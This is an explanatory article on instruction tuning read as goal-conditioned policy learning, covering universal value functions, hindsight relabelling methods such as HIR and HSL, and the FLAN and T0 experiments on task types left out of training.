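# Instruction tuning as goal conditioning for language models

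## What are goal-conditioned policies and instruction tuning?

Instruction tuning is the further training of a pretrained language model on many tasks, each with a written instruction such as "Translate this sentence into French" or "Summarize this article". The same model does all the tasks, and the instruction specifies which one to do. Goal conditioning is an older idea from reinforcement learning, the study of how programs can learn to act from rewards. A goal-conditioned policy is a single decision rule that takes a description of the goal as an extra input, so the same rule can move a robot arm to different corners of a table depending on the goal. In both cases, a designer trains one system and a user later specifies what it should do.

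### From one reward to many goals

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the term with a thermostat. The situation, or state, is the room's temperature. The actions are "heater on" and "heater off", and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. The thermostat switches at random at first and, over many trials, learns a rule something like "on below 70, off otherwise". A policy is usually written π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s.

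The thermostat's target of 70 is specified in the reward rather than given as an input, so training builds it into the policy. An owner who prefers 64 must change the reward and train again. Making the target an input, like the dial on an ordinary thermostat, avoids this. The policy becomes π(a|s,g), where g describes the goal. The reward now depends on g as well, and training has to cover many values of g.

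Navigation shows more clearly what the extra input does. In a grid of cells divided by walls into four rooms with doorways between them, an agent can step north, south, east or west. The state is the agent's current cell, and the goal g is the cell it should reach. Suppose the agent is in a doorway between a western and an eastern room. A good policy gives most of its probability to "west" if g is in the western room and to "east" if g is in the eastern room. Because the state is the same in both cases, a policy of the form π(a|s) would have to give the same probabilities for both goals, and so would fail at one or both. To train the goal-conditioned version, the designer repeatedly draws a random starting cell and goal cell, lets the agent walk, and rewards it for reaching the goal.

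Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) used a four-room grid of this sort in *Universal Value Function Approximators*. Their method learns a value function and derives the policy from it. An ordinary value function V(s) estimates the future reward from state s, giving later rewards less weight. Theirs, V(s,g), also takes a goal g as input. If entering the goal cell earns 1 and everything else earns 0, V(s,g) is high next to g and decreases with the number of steps needed to reach it. An agent that always steps to the neighbouring cell with the highest value for g is following a policy for g, so this one function supplies a policy for every goal it can take as input.

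Learning a separate value function for each goal is wasteful, because states elsewhere have nearly the same values for two goals in the same corner of a room. To use this overlap, Schaul and colleagues arranged known values in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal. They factorized the table, giving each state and each goal a short list of numbers, so that the product of a state's list and a goal's list recovers the corresponding entry. Then they trained one neural network to compute a state's list from its description, and another to do the same for goals. The second network can accept the description of a goal that had no column in the table, but experiments are needed to determine whether the resulting values are good.

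How well the function generalised depended on which goals were missing from training. In another small grid, Schaul and colleagues trained on a random half of the possible goals, and the function was useful on the other half. In the four-room grid, they trained on goals in three rooms and tested on goals in the fourth. On a scale where random moves score 0% and optimal behaviour scores 100%, the policy scored 24%, give or take 8, which is clearly better than chance but far from competent. Even this much transfer had help, because the fourth room's cells had appeared in training as states, though never as goals, and the networks used the same features to describe both.

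### Learning from a missed target

In practice, an agent rewarded only for reaching its goal may never reach it. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the state is a row of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the goal is a particular row. Every step short of the goal earns −1. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so an untrained agent almost never reaches the goal. Its attempts all score equally badly, so it has nothing to learn from.

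Hindsight relabelling makes use of failed attempts by replacing the goal that was missed with one that the behaviour achieved, then training on the behaviour and its new goal. For example, when a hockey shot passes to the right of the net, an ordinary algorithm treats it as a failure, but the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

Suppose the agent is aiming for g but ends in some other state, s_T. The algorithm stores each step with g and the original reward. It then stores the same steps again with s_T as the goal and recalculates the rewards, so the second copy records a success. This is valid because the goal affects only which actions the agent chooses; the puck slides the same way whatever the player was aiming at. The learning algorithm must be able to use actions chosen for a different goal. On the bit-flipping problem, a standard algorithm solved cases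 with up to 13 bits, or up to 50 with relabelling. Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to push, slide and lift objects to target positions, using only success or failure as feedback.

For this to work, the designer has to supply a test that returns 1 if a given state satisfies a given goal, and a mapping from any state to a goal it satisfies. Both are trivial for a box on a table. The test checks whether the box is close enough to the target, and the mapping returns the box's position. Andrychowicz and colleagues describe the assumption about the mapping as "not very restrictive", which is fair for positions. It is much less fair for goals such as "write a persuasive letter", because people disagree about whether a given letter passes, and even more about what instruction a bad letter would have satisfied.

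### Goals as sentences

Sentences are an easier way for users to specify goals than coordinates or images. *Goal representations for instruction following* (He and Myers, 2023) points out that to show a robot an image of the finished job, one would usually have to do the job first. Terry Winograd's 1972 program SHRDLU already obeyed typed commands in a simulated world, but Winograd had to code the grammar and the meaning of every word by hand. In *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (Hermann, Hill and colleagues, 2017), an agent instead learned the words from reward. It received a view of a room and an instruction such as "pick the pink striped ladder". The right object earned a positive reward, while a plain pink ladder or a pink striped chair earned a negative one, so an agent that ignored "striped" or "ladder" would be penalized. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed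 by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) describes single policies that take the current instruction as an input, mostly with artificial language built from simple patterns and a small vocabulary.

In *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, Lynch and Sermanet (2020) trained a simulated robot to follow free-form sentences. The paper presents a progression from π(a|s) to π(a|s,g) to π(a|s,l), where l is a sentence. Relabelling is harder with sentences than with goal images, because any camera frame the robot reaches can serve as a goal image, but frames don't come with sentences. Lynch and Sermanet therefore showed people short clips of the robot and asked what instruction would take it from the first frame to the last. Less than 1% of the data needed these labels, because the policy learned most of its motor control from goal images. Later agents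 applied the approach to commercial video games. Those in *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) take free-form instructions and screen images and return keyboard and mouse actions. Google DeepMind's successor, described in *SIMA 2* (2025), is built on a Gemini language model.

An agent can take sentences as input without having learned much about what they mean. In a small trial reported in *RoboFollow* (2026), π0.5, a recent robot model, succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts on instructions from its training and in 6 of 40 on new instructions about the same objects. The two sets of instructions differed in difficulty, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

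### Language models, prompts and instructions

A language model gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, it learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, without targeting any particular task. OpenAI's GPT-2, announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), learned this way from 40 gigabytes of web text. A model that has only been pretrained continues the text it is given, which may not mean doing what the text asks. In Lambert's example, such a model may continue the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", since questions often come in lists. After instruction tuning, it replies that the capital is Paris.

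One way to get a pretrained model to do a particular task is fine-tuning, which continues the training on examples of that task, such as English sentences with their French translations. The resulting model translates even though its input contains no instruction to translate, just as the first thermostat's input didn't include the number 70. Prompting leaves the model's parameters unchanged and arranges the text so that the desired output is a likely continuation. In the GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) put "TL;DR:" after news articles and took what the model wrote next as a summary. Removing this cue lowered the average score on a standard measure of overlap with reference summaries by 6.4 points, so the cue did steer the model. But the summaries were rather poor, scoring barely higher than three sentences picked at random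 from the article.

Tests of this kind are called zero-shot, which now generally means that the prompt contains an instruction or cue but no solved examples. Radford and colleagues used the term more loosely, for any test without further training. For translation, they included example pairs in the prompt, which later papers call few-shot prompting.

The same paper has an early general statement of the idea behind instruction tuning. Radford and colleagues write that a system for one task estimates p(output | input), the probability of an output given an input. A general system has to do different things with the same input, so it should estimate p(output | input, task). This is the same change as going from π(a|s) to π(a|s,g). Designers had often built the task into the model's architecture, for instance with separate components for separate tasks. The task can instead be part of the text,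 an approach Radford and colleagues took from McCann and others, who in 2018 had trained a single model on ten tasks in a common text format. A training example for translation is then one sequence made up of the words "translate to french", followed by the English text and the French text.

The GPT-2 paper added the conjecture that nobody needs to write such examples, because the web is already full of them. For example, people quote a French phrase and then say what it means, and a model must learn some translation to predict such passages well. The conjecture held up, though the 2019 results were modest. GPT-2's translations into French scored slightly below word-by-word substitution from a dictionary that an earlier system had inferred, and the model answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly.

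Instruction tuning still states the task in the text, but deliberately trains the model to do it. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) define it as finetuning on "a collection of datasets described via instructions". They took more than 60 existing datasets and wrote ten templates for each. A template is a sentence pattern that turns a dataset record into an instruction and a target answer. For example, a record with an English sentence and its French version becomes "Please translate this sentence to French: 'The dog runs.'", with "Le chien court." as the target. The instruction mixture is all the tasks, wordings and answers, together with the weights that set how often each dataset is sampled.

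Instruction tuning uses supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the given answers token by token. Lambert notes that the objective is the same as in pretraining, except that the prompt's tokens do not count towards it, so the model learns to answer instructions rather than write them. Instruction tuning differs from fine-tuning for one task because its data covers many tasks. The input alone therefore no longer determines the right output, and the model also needs the instruction. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) state in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* that a language model can be considered a goal-conditioned policy with the instruction as its goal. In current practice, instruction tuning is usually the first of several stages, followed by training on human preferences and on tasks with checkable answers.

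In the grid example, whether the policy carried over to goals it was not trained on depended on whether those goals were scattered cells or a whole room. The same distinction applies to language tasks. A model trained on some translation datasets may do well on another one, but this is little evidence that it can do other types of task. Wei and colleagues therefore leave out whole task types, which is like leaving out a whole room. They count a dataset as unseen only if training included no dataset with the same kind of input and the same kind of output.

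Schaul and colleagues set aside "the thorny issue of where goals come from" and, for the video game Ms. Pac-Man, defined the goals by hand, one for each pellet on the screen. A user of that system can only choose among the pellets. An instruction-tuned model accepts any sentence, which makes it harder to see how much its designer decided in choosing the tasks, the answers and, in later methods, the rewards.

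## In what sense does instruction tuning train one policy for many goals?

An instruction-tuned language model has exactly the form of a goal-conditioned policy, with the instruction as the goal. It assigns a probability to each possible next token given the instruction, an input and the reply so far. How far the similarity goes beyond form depends on the training. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate the answers paired with each instruction, without checking whether a reply follows the instruction, while reinforcement learning adds that check. Relabelling is closer still to goal-conditioned learning, because it takes a reply that did not follow its instruction and trains the model to give that reply to an instruction the reply does satisfy.

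### The mapping from robots to text

Suppose a user gives a model a news article about a city council's decision to close a bridge, with the instruction "Summarize this article in three words." The instruction is the goal g and the article is the input x. The reply y is a sequence of tokens y_1, y_2, …, and each token is an action. When the model chooses token y_t, the state s_t consists of the article and the tokens it has already written. The policy is π(y_t | s_t, g).

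| | Robot arm pushing a box | Language model summarizing an article |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A target position on the table | "Summarize this article in three words" |
| State | Joint angles, and the box's position and speed | The article and the reply so far |
| Action | A small movement of the gripper | The next token |
| Effect of an action | Depends on physics | The token joins the end of the reply |
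| Test of success | The box is within a fixed distance of the target | Someone, or some program, judges the reply |

Zhang and colleagues described the correspondence between instruction tuning and goal conditioning in 2023, six years after hindsight relabelling appeared in robotics. The papers that introduced instruction tuning mostly do not use the terms of goal conditioning, so this interpretation was largely applied to them afterwards.

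The fourth row of the table shows how text is unusual. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) notes that the current state and the chosen token fully determine the next state. A robot can easily check whether the box has arrived, but getting it there is hard. A language model can produce any string by writing out its tokens, so the difficulty lies in identifying which strings satisfy the instruction.

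Describing a language model as a goal-conditioned policy becomes informative only with instruction tuning, because training on many tasks penalizes a model that ignores the instruction. The notation also fits GPT-2 before any tuning, since GPT-2 predicted the next token from the preceding text and one could call the first sentence of any text the goal.

### Learning from written answers

The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

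π_θ(y | g, x) = π_θ(y_1 | s_1, g) × π_θ(y_2 | s_2, g) × … × π_θ(y_T | s_T, g)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and the last token, y_T, marks the end of the reply. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts θ to maximize the expected log-probability of the given answers:

J_SFT(θ) = E[log π_θ(y | g, x)], with (g, x, y) drawn from the instruction mixture

*Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) writes the same quantity with a minus sign, as a loss to minimize. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so each token of the answer contributes one term.

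Suppose the written answer to the bridge request is "Council closes bridge", with one token per word. The model might give "Council" a probability of 0.5, "closes" 0.2, "bridge" 0.5 and the end-of-reply token 0.1, which makes the probability of the whole answer 0.005. Training raises all four token probabilities. Only the last has much to do with the three-word limit, but it has the same weight in the sum as the others. The model doesn't generate replies during this training, so even if it would have written the seven words "The council will close the bridge Monday", that reply would not affect the training.

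Roboticists call this behaviour cloning. The learner is trained on what a demonstrator did in each state and becomes more likely to do the same. Wulfmeier and colleagues treat maximum-likelihood training of language models as the equivalent method. When the goal g is also an input, the method becomes goal-conditioned imitation learning, which Lynch and Sermanet used to train a robot on free-form sentences.

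For any instruction and input, the objective is highest when the model's probabilities match the proportions of the answers in the mixture. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) expresses this through the forward KL divergence, a measure of mismatch that becomes very large when the model gives almost no probability to an answer that occurs in the data. The model therefore learns to give probability to everything its demonstrators did, including their mistakes. If a fifth of the written answers to requests for a three-word answer were too long, the best policy by this measure would give answers that are too long a fifth of the time.

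Imitation also leaves gaps in the model's training states. During training, the reply so far always comes from the written answer, but in use it comes from the model. If the model writes a fourth word when asked for a three-word summary, it is in a state that no correct demonstration contains. Wulfmeier and colleagues describe how such errors can compound as each one takes the model further from its training data, and the risk grows with the length of the reply.

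### Learning from scores

In the reinforcement-learning form, the model writes its own replies and receives a score for each:

J_RL(θ) = E[R(g, x, y)], with (g, x) drawn from the mixture and y drawn from π_θ(y | g, x)

The reward R(g, x, y) measures how well the reply carries out the instruction. InstructGPT's reward is a network trained on human comparisons, and some later systems use a program that checks the reply. The instruction is therefore both an input to the policy and part of the standard for judging it.

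A word counter would give the seven-word summary a reward of 0. The basic update increases J_RL by following the average of R(g, x, y) × ∇ log π_θ(y | g, x), where ∇ log π_θ is the direction in parameter space that makes a reply more probable. With rewards of 0 and 1, a successful reply has the same effect as a demonstration, and a failed one has no effect. Practical algorithms usually subtract an average reward first, so failures become less probable when other attempts succeed. But if every attempt is seven words long, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing. The bit-flipping agent had the same problem when it never reached its target row.

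Partial credit gives the model more to learn from but can hide which constraint a reply failed. *Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) divides an instruction into separate constraints and compares two scores. The strict score is 1 only if the reply meets every constraint, and the lenient score is the share of constraints met. If the bridge request has two constraints, accuracy and length, the accurate seven-word summary gets a lenient score of 0.5. "Mayor wins election" also gets 0.5, because it meets the length constraint with three words but is false.

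### Hindsight Instruction Relabeling

Zhang, Liu and their co-authors designed Hindsight Instruction Relabeling (HIR) so that a model could learn from failed replies through ordinary supervised training. HIR alternates between two phases. In the sampling phase, the model answers a batch of questions x under a fixed instruction g, with enough randomness for its answers to vary. In the relabelling phase, a feedback function R(g, x, y) evaluates each answer y, and a second function, φ, uses the result to select an instruction g* that the answer does satisfy. The model then trains on (g*, x, y) as if y had been a demonstration for g*.

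The method allows many kinds of new instruction. For example, Zhang and colleagues suggest using a learned reward model to relabel an answer by its rank, as in "give me an answer that ranks about 75% in training data". Their experiments used only two instructions, "Generate a correct answer to this problem" and "Generate a wrong answer to this problem". The model was given the first instruction when sampling, and a script replaced it with the second whenever the final answer was wrong. The method also relabels parts of replies, training the model to complete a reply given the new instruction and the reply's beginning.

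A model trained this way could still learn to give the same answer under both instructions. To discourage this, Zhang and colleagues added a contrastive loss. Writing Y_i for the i-th reply in a batch of n, and g_i and x_i for its instruction and question, the loss is

L_contrast = −Σ_i log [π_θ(Y_i | g_i, x_i) / Σ_k π_θ(Y_i | g_k, x_k)]

where k runs over the whole batch. The fraction is close to 1 when the reply is far more probable under its own instruction and question than under the others. If the model ignored both, all n probabilities would be equal and the fraction would be 1/n. A further term rewards variety, so that sampling doesn't settle on one answer too early.

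Zhang and colleagues tested HIR on 12 reasoning tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. They started from FLAN-T5-large, which Google had instruction-tuned, and trained a separate copy for each task on 80% of its questions. One comparison method was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Another was Final-Answer RL, which samples answers, discards the wrong ones and imitates the rest. As a reference, they fine-tuned the model on the correct answers, which none of the other methods used as training targets. The table gives accuracy in percent on the remaining questions for five of the tasks, and the mean over all 12.

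| Task | Before training | PPO | Final-Answer RL | HIR | Fine-tuning on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking five shuffled objects | 15.6 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 61.2 | 17.0 |
| Tracking seven shuffled objects | 6.6 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 42.6 | 13.4 |
| Date understanding | 35.1 | 90.5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 96.0 |
| Geometric shapes | 9.7 | 11.0 | 66.7 | 90.3 | 90.0 |
| Word sorting | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 24.7 |
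| Mean of 12 tasks | 26.8 | 34.7 | 56.2 | 67.7 | 64.1 |

HIR leads PPO by about 33 points and Final-Answer RL by about 11. (The paper's introduction assigns these two gaps to the wrong methods.) Final-Answer RL is the more useful comparison because it used the same code and settings but discarded the failures. More than half of HIR's lead over it comes from the tasks of tracking five and seven objects. These results are odd, since fine-tuning on the correct answers reached only 17.0% on a question with five options, where guessing gives 20%. Training settings mattered a lot. Without label smoothing, a technique that stops the model from putting all its probability on the target token, HIR's accuracy on one logic task fell from 91.7% to 23.3%, below the untrained model's 33.3%. On word sorting, the model almost never produced a correct list before training, and training on many incorrect lists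 did little to help.

The experiment provides only narrow evidence about goal conditioning, because each model learned one task with two possible goals, one of them useless to a user. It shows that failed answers can be useful training data when the instruction describes them correctly, but it does not test whether a model trained on many relabelled instructions would follow a new one.

This two-instruction scheme would label the seven-word summary "Generate a wrong answer to this problem", which is true but leaves out the length. "Summarize this article in seven words" is a better label because it teaches the model something about counting. *Replay Failures as Successes* deletes whatever constraints the reply missed, so it would use "Summarize this article", which is equally valid but teaches nothing about counting. It also keeps the original pair, marked as a failure, so the model is trained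 on the same seven words with a score of 0 under one instruction and 1 under another. With this method, a seven-billion-parameter model went from satisfying 72.6% of the prompts in IFEval, a test of checkable instructions, to 81.0%. Ordinary reinforcement learning with partial credit reached 77.3%.

### Relabelling web text and the actions of agents

Relabelling can also start from text that nobody wrote in response to an instruction. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, assumed that some web passages would make good answers to possible user instructions. They trained a model on 3,200 human-written pairs of instructions and answers to predict the instruction from the answer. This backward model, p(g | y), then generated an instruction for each of about 502,000 passages. A forward model, trained on the same pairs in the usual direction, scored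 the new pairs on a five-point scale. After two rounds of scoring and retraining, about 42,000 pairs remained.

Adding more of the highest-rated pairs steadily improved the model, while adding more unfiltered pairs did not. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the final 65-billion-parameter model to OpenAI's text-davinci-003 on 83.7% of prompts, compared with 71.8% for a model of the same size trained on 9,000 human-annotated examples.

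Instruction backtranslation is a looser form of the hindsight relabelling used in robotics. Hindsight relabelling replaces a goal the robot missed with the one it reached, whereas backtranslation starts from a passage with no missed goal and guesses an instruction the passage might answer. Given the sentence "The council will close the bridge Monday", a backward model might propose "What is happening to the bridge?" or "Write a headline about the bridge." Neither instruction asks for a seven-word answer, so training on either pair would teach the model nothing about length.

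Relabelling comes closer to its origins when it is applied to agents, because an agent acts in an environment that responds. *Spinning Straw into Gold* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called Hindsight Supervised Learning (HSL) and tests it mainly on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. In one run, an agent that had to cool a cup and put it in a cabinet instead put a mug on the fridge. A second, larger language model reads the record of each run and lists every goal the agent achieved, including intermediate goals in successful runs. It also marks which actions contributed to each goal. The agent then trains on the run up to the point where it achieved the goal, with that goal as its instruction and irrelevant actions left out of the loss. This masking is needed because a relabelled run can include actions that don't serve the new goal, such as wandering between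 rooms looking for a cup when the new goal is to move a mug.

The agent reaches easy goals by accident far more often than hard ones, so HSL also samples the relabelled runs unevenly. A run of T actions, n of them relevant, gets the weight n × (n/T)^0.8, which favours long tasks done without detours. The agent trains on these runs alongside ordinary demonstrations. In rooms it had not seen in training, it succeeded 97.8% of the time, compared with 78.4% for an agent trained on demonstrations alone. With only 800 demonstrations, it reached 83.6%, more than an agent trained on over 3,200 demonstrations alone. In a shopping simulation, where each run can satisfy only one goal, HSL raised the average score by just three points.

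The simplest version, which relabels only failed runs and only by their final outcome, did much worse. With 800 demonstrations, it still raised success in unfamiliar rooms from 55.2% to 67.9%, but with the full set it lowered success from 78.4% to 70.2%. Li and colleagues point out that a better agent leaves fewer failures to relabel, which would explain why the benefit shrank but not why relabeling lowered success.

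In *AgentHER*, Ding (2026) fine-tuned models on failed web-browsing runs, paired either with their original instructions or with new instructions that the runs satisfied. Models trained on the relabelled runs had success rates 12 to 13 points higher on new tasks. Both versions came from the same pool of failures, so the gain depended on matching the instruction to the behaviour.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

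An instruction-tuned model receives the goal and the state in the same text. Andrychowicz and colleagues also joined the goal to the state before passing them to the network, but their network received the goal in a fixed position. A chat format may mark where the user's turn begins, but it doesn't mark which sentences in that turn are instructions. An article included in the turn can contain commands of its own, so the model has to work out which words set the task.

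The training loss doesn't have to respect the boundary between instruction and answer either. Shi and colleagues trained models to predict both, which adds log p(g, x) to the objective and so teaches the model how users write. This often helped, particularly when instructions were long and answers short. On one such dataset, the model's win rate against text-davinci-003 rose from 4.4% to 9.8%. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) similarly recommends giving instruction tokens a low to moderate weight instead of none. This only qualifies the reading of instruction tuning as goal conditioning, because a goal-conditioned policy can learn to predict its goals as a side task. However, the designer can no longer guarantee which words the model will treat as the goal.

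A more damaging difference is that a robot's goals come with a test for success, while supervised instruction data contain only an instruction and an answer. In those data, "in three words" means whatever people did when they answered such requests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on training language models, makes the general point that imitation can teach what people can demonstrate, but not what they can only judge.

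Supervised instruction tuning is goal conditioning only in a weak sense, because it trains the model to imitate answers given a goal rather than to achieve the goal. In *Replay Failures as Successes*, a seven-billion-parameter model trained to imitate GPT-5's answers satisfied 75.6% of IFEval's prompts, fewer than when it was trained on the same instructions with either form of reinforcement learning. On another test of complex instructions, the imitation-trained model did worse than it had before training.

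Demonstrations also teach style. "Council closes bridge" and "Bridge repairs approved" both satisfy the request, but a model trained only on the first becomes more likely to write that one and to adopt its headline style. A demonstrator who always approaches a box from the left likewise teaches a robot that habit along with the pushing. Style therefore complicates the view of instruction tuning as goal conditioning but does not refute it. In principle, a designer can make a style part of the goal. Li and colleagues did this when they added "Answer in the style of an AI Assistant" to their human-written examples and a different sentence to the web passages. Any habits that such a label does not cover still become default behaviour.

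Text goals come with no measure of distance. A box's distance from its target can be measured in centimetres, but there is no agreed scale for how far a letter is from being persuasive. Hindsight relabelling doesn't need a scale, because it only tests whether a goal was met. The simulated arm in *Hindsight Experience Replay* learned better from success and failure than from rewards based on distance. The lack of a scale matters more when the model has to apply what it learns from one instruction or reply to another.

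*Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback* (Misra, Pacchiano and Schapire, 2024) studies this mathematically. In each round, a learner receives an instruction and responds, and a teacher then states an instruction that fits the response. The learner never sees its reward, which is the probability that the teacher would have described the response with the original instruction. This probability is a graded measure of success that doesn't require a distance between sentences. But the paper proves that, in the worst case, the learner's total shortfall over T rounds grows at least in proportion to √(KT), where K is the number of possible responses. K is very large for language models, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^33 replies of seven tokens.

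Misra and colleagues give an algorithm whose shortfall does not depend on K, provided that responses have a known description in a small number of features and the teacher's probabilities depend on those features in a simple way. A pretrained language model may supply suitable features, in which case pretraining provides the structure that a robot gets from coordinates. The lack of a distance therefore limits the comparison with goal conditioning and makes success on new instructions depend heavily on what the model knew before tuning.

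Finally, a relabeller for text must understand language, whereas one for a box-moving task only has to read off the box's position. *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents* (2023) notes that several sentences may fit one state, such as "Lift a banana" and "Lift something yellow", and that no formula produces any of them. *RELACE* (2026) avoids the problem for agents by making the hindsight goal "reach the following exact observation", which works because reaching an observation takes skill. The equivalent for text would be an instruction like "Write exactly these seven words", which can be made to fit any reply and teaches only copying.

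The relabeller therefore has to learn how to describe what a run achieved. In *HIGhER* (Cideron, Seurin and colleagues, 2019), it learned from the agent's own earlier successes, so the agent had to succeed at something first. HSL used a model with 70 billion parameters to relabel the runs of an agent with one billion. In a check of 200 relabelled runs, 20 had wrong labels. One label said the agent had put a cool tomato in the fridge when it had only cooled the tomato. Still, the same large model completed only 20.9% of the tasks in unfamiliar rooms when it acted as the agent, so it was much better at recognizing what a run had achieved than at doing the tasks.

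The comparison still holds despite this difficulty, but relabelling no longer provides supervision without extra work, and the designer must also choose which goals count as valid. HSL's relabeller worked from a written description of these goals. Even among valid goals, the relabelled data contained more examples of those the agent often reached by chance. With 800 demonstrations, the agent succeeded every time at putting an object somewhere, but it completed only about 55% of "examine" tasks, which rarely happened by chance and made up less than 5% of the relabelled data.

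## What did FLAN, T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions find on task types left out of training?

In the FLAN, T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions experiments, published in 2021 and 2022, instruction tuning improved language models on types of task they had not been tuned on. The gains varied with the model's size and pretraining, what the researchers left out of training, and whether the test prompts resembled the training prompts. The scores don't describe what current models can do, but the comparisons between tuned and untuned models are still informative.

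An earlier project, Natural Instructions, had already shown that results depend heavily on which tasks are left out of training. In *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) collected the instructions that researchers had given to crowdworkers when building nine existing datasets. They divided these into 61 small tasks, such as writing a question about a given fact or inventing a plausible wrong answer. They trained BART, a model with only 140 million parameters, on 49 of the tasks and tested it on the other 12, two from each of six categories. On a 100-point measure of word overlap with a reference answer, BART scored 32 when each input came with its instructions, which included solved examples, and 13 without them.

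When Mishra and colleagues left a single task out of training, writing questions for a dataset called QASC, BART scored 56 on it. When they left out every question-writing task, BART scored 17 on that category. GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model from 2020 that they used without further training, scored 33 on both tests, which suggests that the tests were about equally hard. So BART beat a model over a thousand times its size only when it had been trained on other question-writing tasks.

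### FLAN: one task type at a time

Wei and colleagues sorted FLAN's 62 datasets into 12 clusters by task type. The clusters include translation, sentiment analysis, and natural language inference, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. To test each cluster, they trained a new copy of the model on the others, so FLAN refers to several models, each trained without a different cluster. They also left out some clusters closely related to the one being tested. For example, the copy tested on natural language inference was not trained to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing.

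Every copy of FLAN started from LaMDA-PT, a Google language model with 137 billion parameters. Up to three of the ten templates for each dataset reversed the task, so a dataset of labelled film reviews also produced requests to write a review. If a question had a fixed set of possible answers, the prompt listed them.

Wei and colleagues compared FLAN with LaMDA-PT, the same model before instruction tuning, and with GPT-3's published scores. They gave LaMDA-PT the prompts that OpenAI had written for GPT-3, because an untuned model handles ordinary instructions poorly. The tuned and untuned models therefore received different prompts, and neither set was optimized for LaMDA-PT.

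FLAN outperformed zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. On ten, it also outperformed GPT-3 when GPT-3 had solved examples in its prompt. Both counts use the template that did best on separate labelled examples from the same dataset, which a strict zero-shot test would not use. The table instead gives FLAN's average percent correct across templates for five datasets. Only the models in the last column had solved examples in their prompts.

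| Dataset and task | Guessing | LaMDA-PT | GPT-3 | FLAN | Model trained on the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI R3: does a statement follow from a passage? | 33.3 | 39.3 | 34.5 | 47.0 | 43.5 |
| RTE: does one sentence follow from another? | 50.0 | 73.3 | 63.5 | 78.3 | 92.5 |
| OpenBookQA: answer a science question | 25.0 | 41.8 | 57.6 | 77.4 | 85.4 |
| StoryCloze: choose the ending of a story | 50.0 | 79.5 | 83.2 | 92.2 | 89.2 |
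| Winogrande: work out what a pronoun refers to | 50.0 | 68.3 | 70.2 | 67.3 | 65.8 |

The last column is a weak standard for ANLI, StoryCloze and Winogrande because the trained model there was BERT-large, which is far smaller than FLAN. On other datasets, FLAN was often far behind models trained for the task, so a model could beat GPT-3 without examples and still be bad at the task. On SNLI, another inference dataset, FLAN averaged 43.0%, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 91.3% for a trained model.

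On French-to-English translation, LaMDA-PT scored 7.2 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with reference translations, when given no examples, and 34.7 with five solved examples in its prompt. A version of FLAN tuned without any translation datasets scored 35.5 with no examples. LaMDA-PT could evidently translate already, and tuning on other tasks enabled it to do so from an instruction alone.

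Tuning helped much less when the task was to finish a sentence or paragraph. FLAN beat LaMDA-PT on only three of seven commonsense and pronoun datasets in this form. Wei and colleagues argue that pretraining already teaches a model to continue text, so an instruction adds almost nothing. StoryCloze is an exception, with a gain of nearly 13 points.

To test whether variety in training mattered, Wei and colleagues held out three clusters and trained models on between one and seven others, adding the clusters with the most datasets first. Average performance on the held-out clusters rose with each addition except sentiment analysis, and was still rising at seven. Since they used only one order, the experiment can't show which clusters contributed most. With all seven clusters in the mixture, using up to four datasets from each instead of one raised performance by almost 10% on average. Using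 ten templates per dataset instead of one made little difference, but removing the instructions from training lowered performance considerably.

### T0: four task types at once

FLAN's design leaves open whether a single model can handle several unfamiliar types. Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, tested this by training one model, T0, without any datasets from four task types:

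- natural language inference
- coreference resolution, which includes working out what a pronoun refers to
- sentence completion
- word sense disambiguation, such as deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences

The T0 researchers held natural language inference out of training partly because most people can do it without being trained. They also held out sentence completion because it might be similar enough to inference to give the model useful practice.

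T0 has 11 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as FLAN. It started from T5, a Google model with an encoder that reads the whole prompt and a decoder that generates the answer. GPT-3 and LaMDA-PT are decoder-only models, which process the prompt and answer as a single sequence from left to right. T5 also differed in its pretraining, which consisted mainly of restoring short passages deleted from text, followed by next-token prediction on about a tenth as many tokens.

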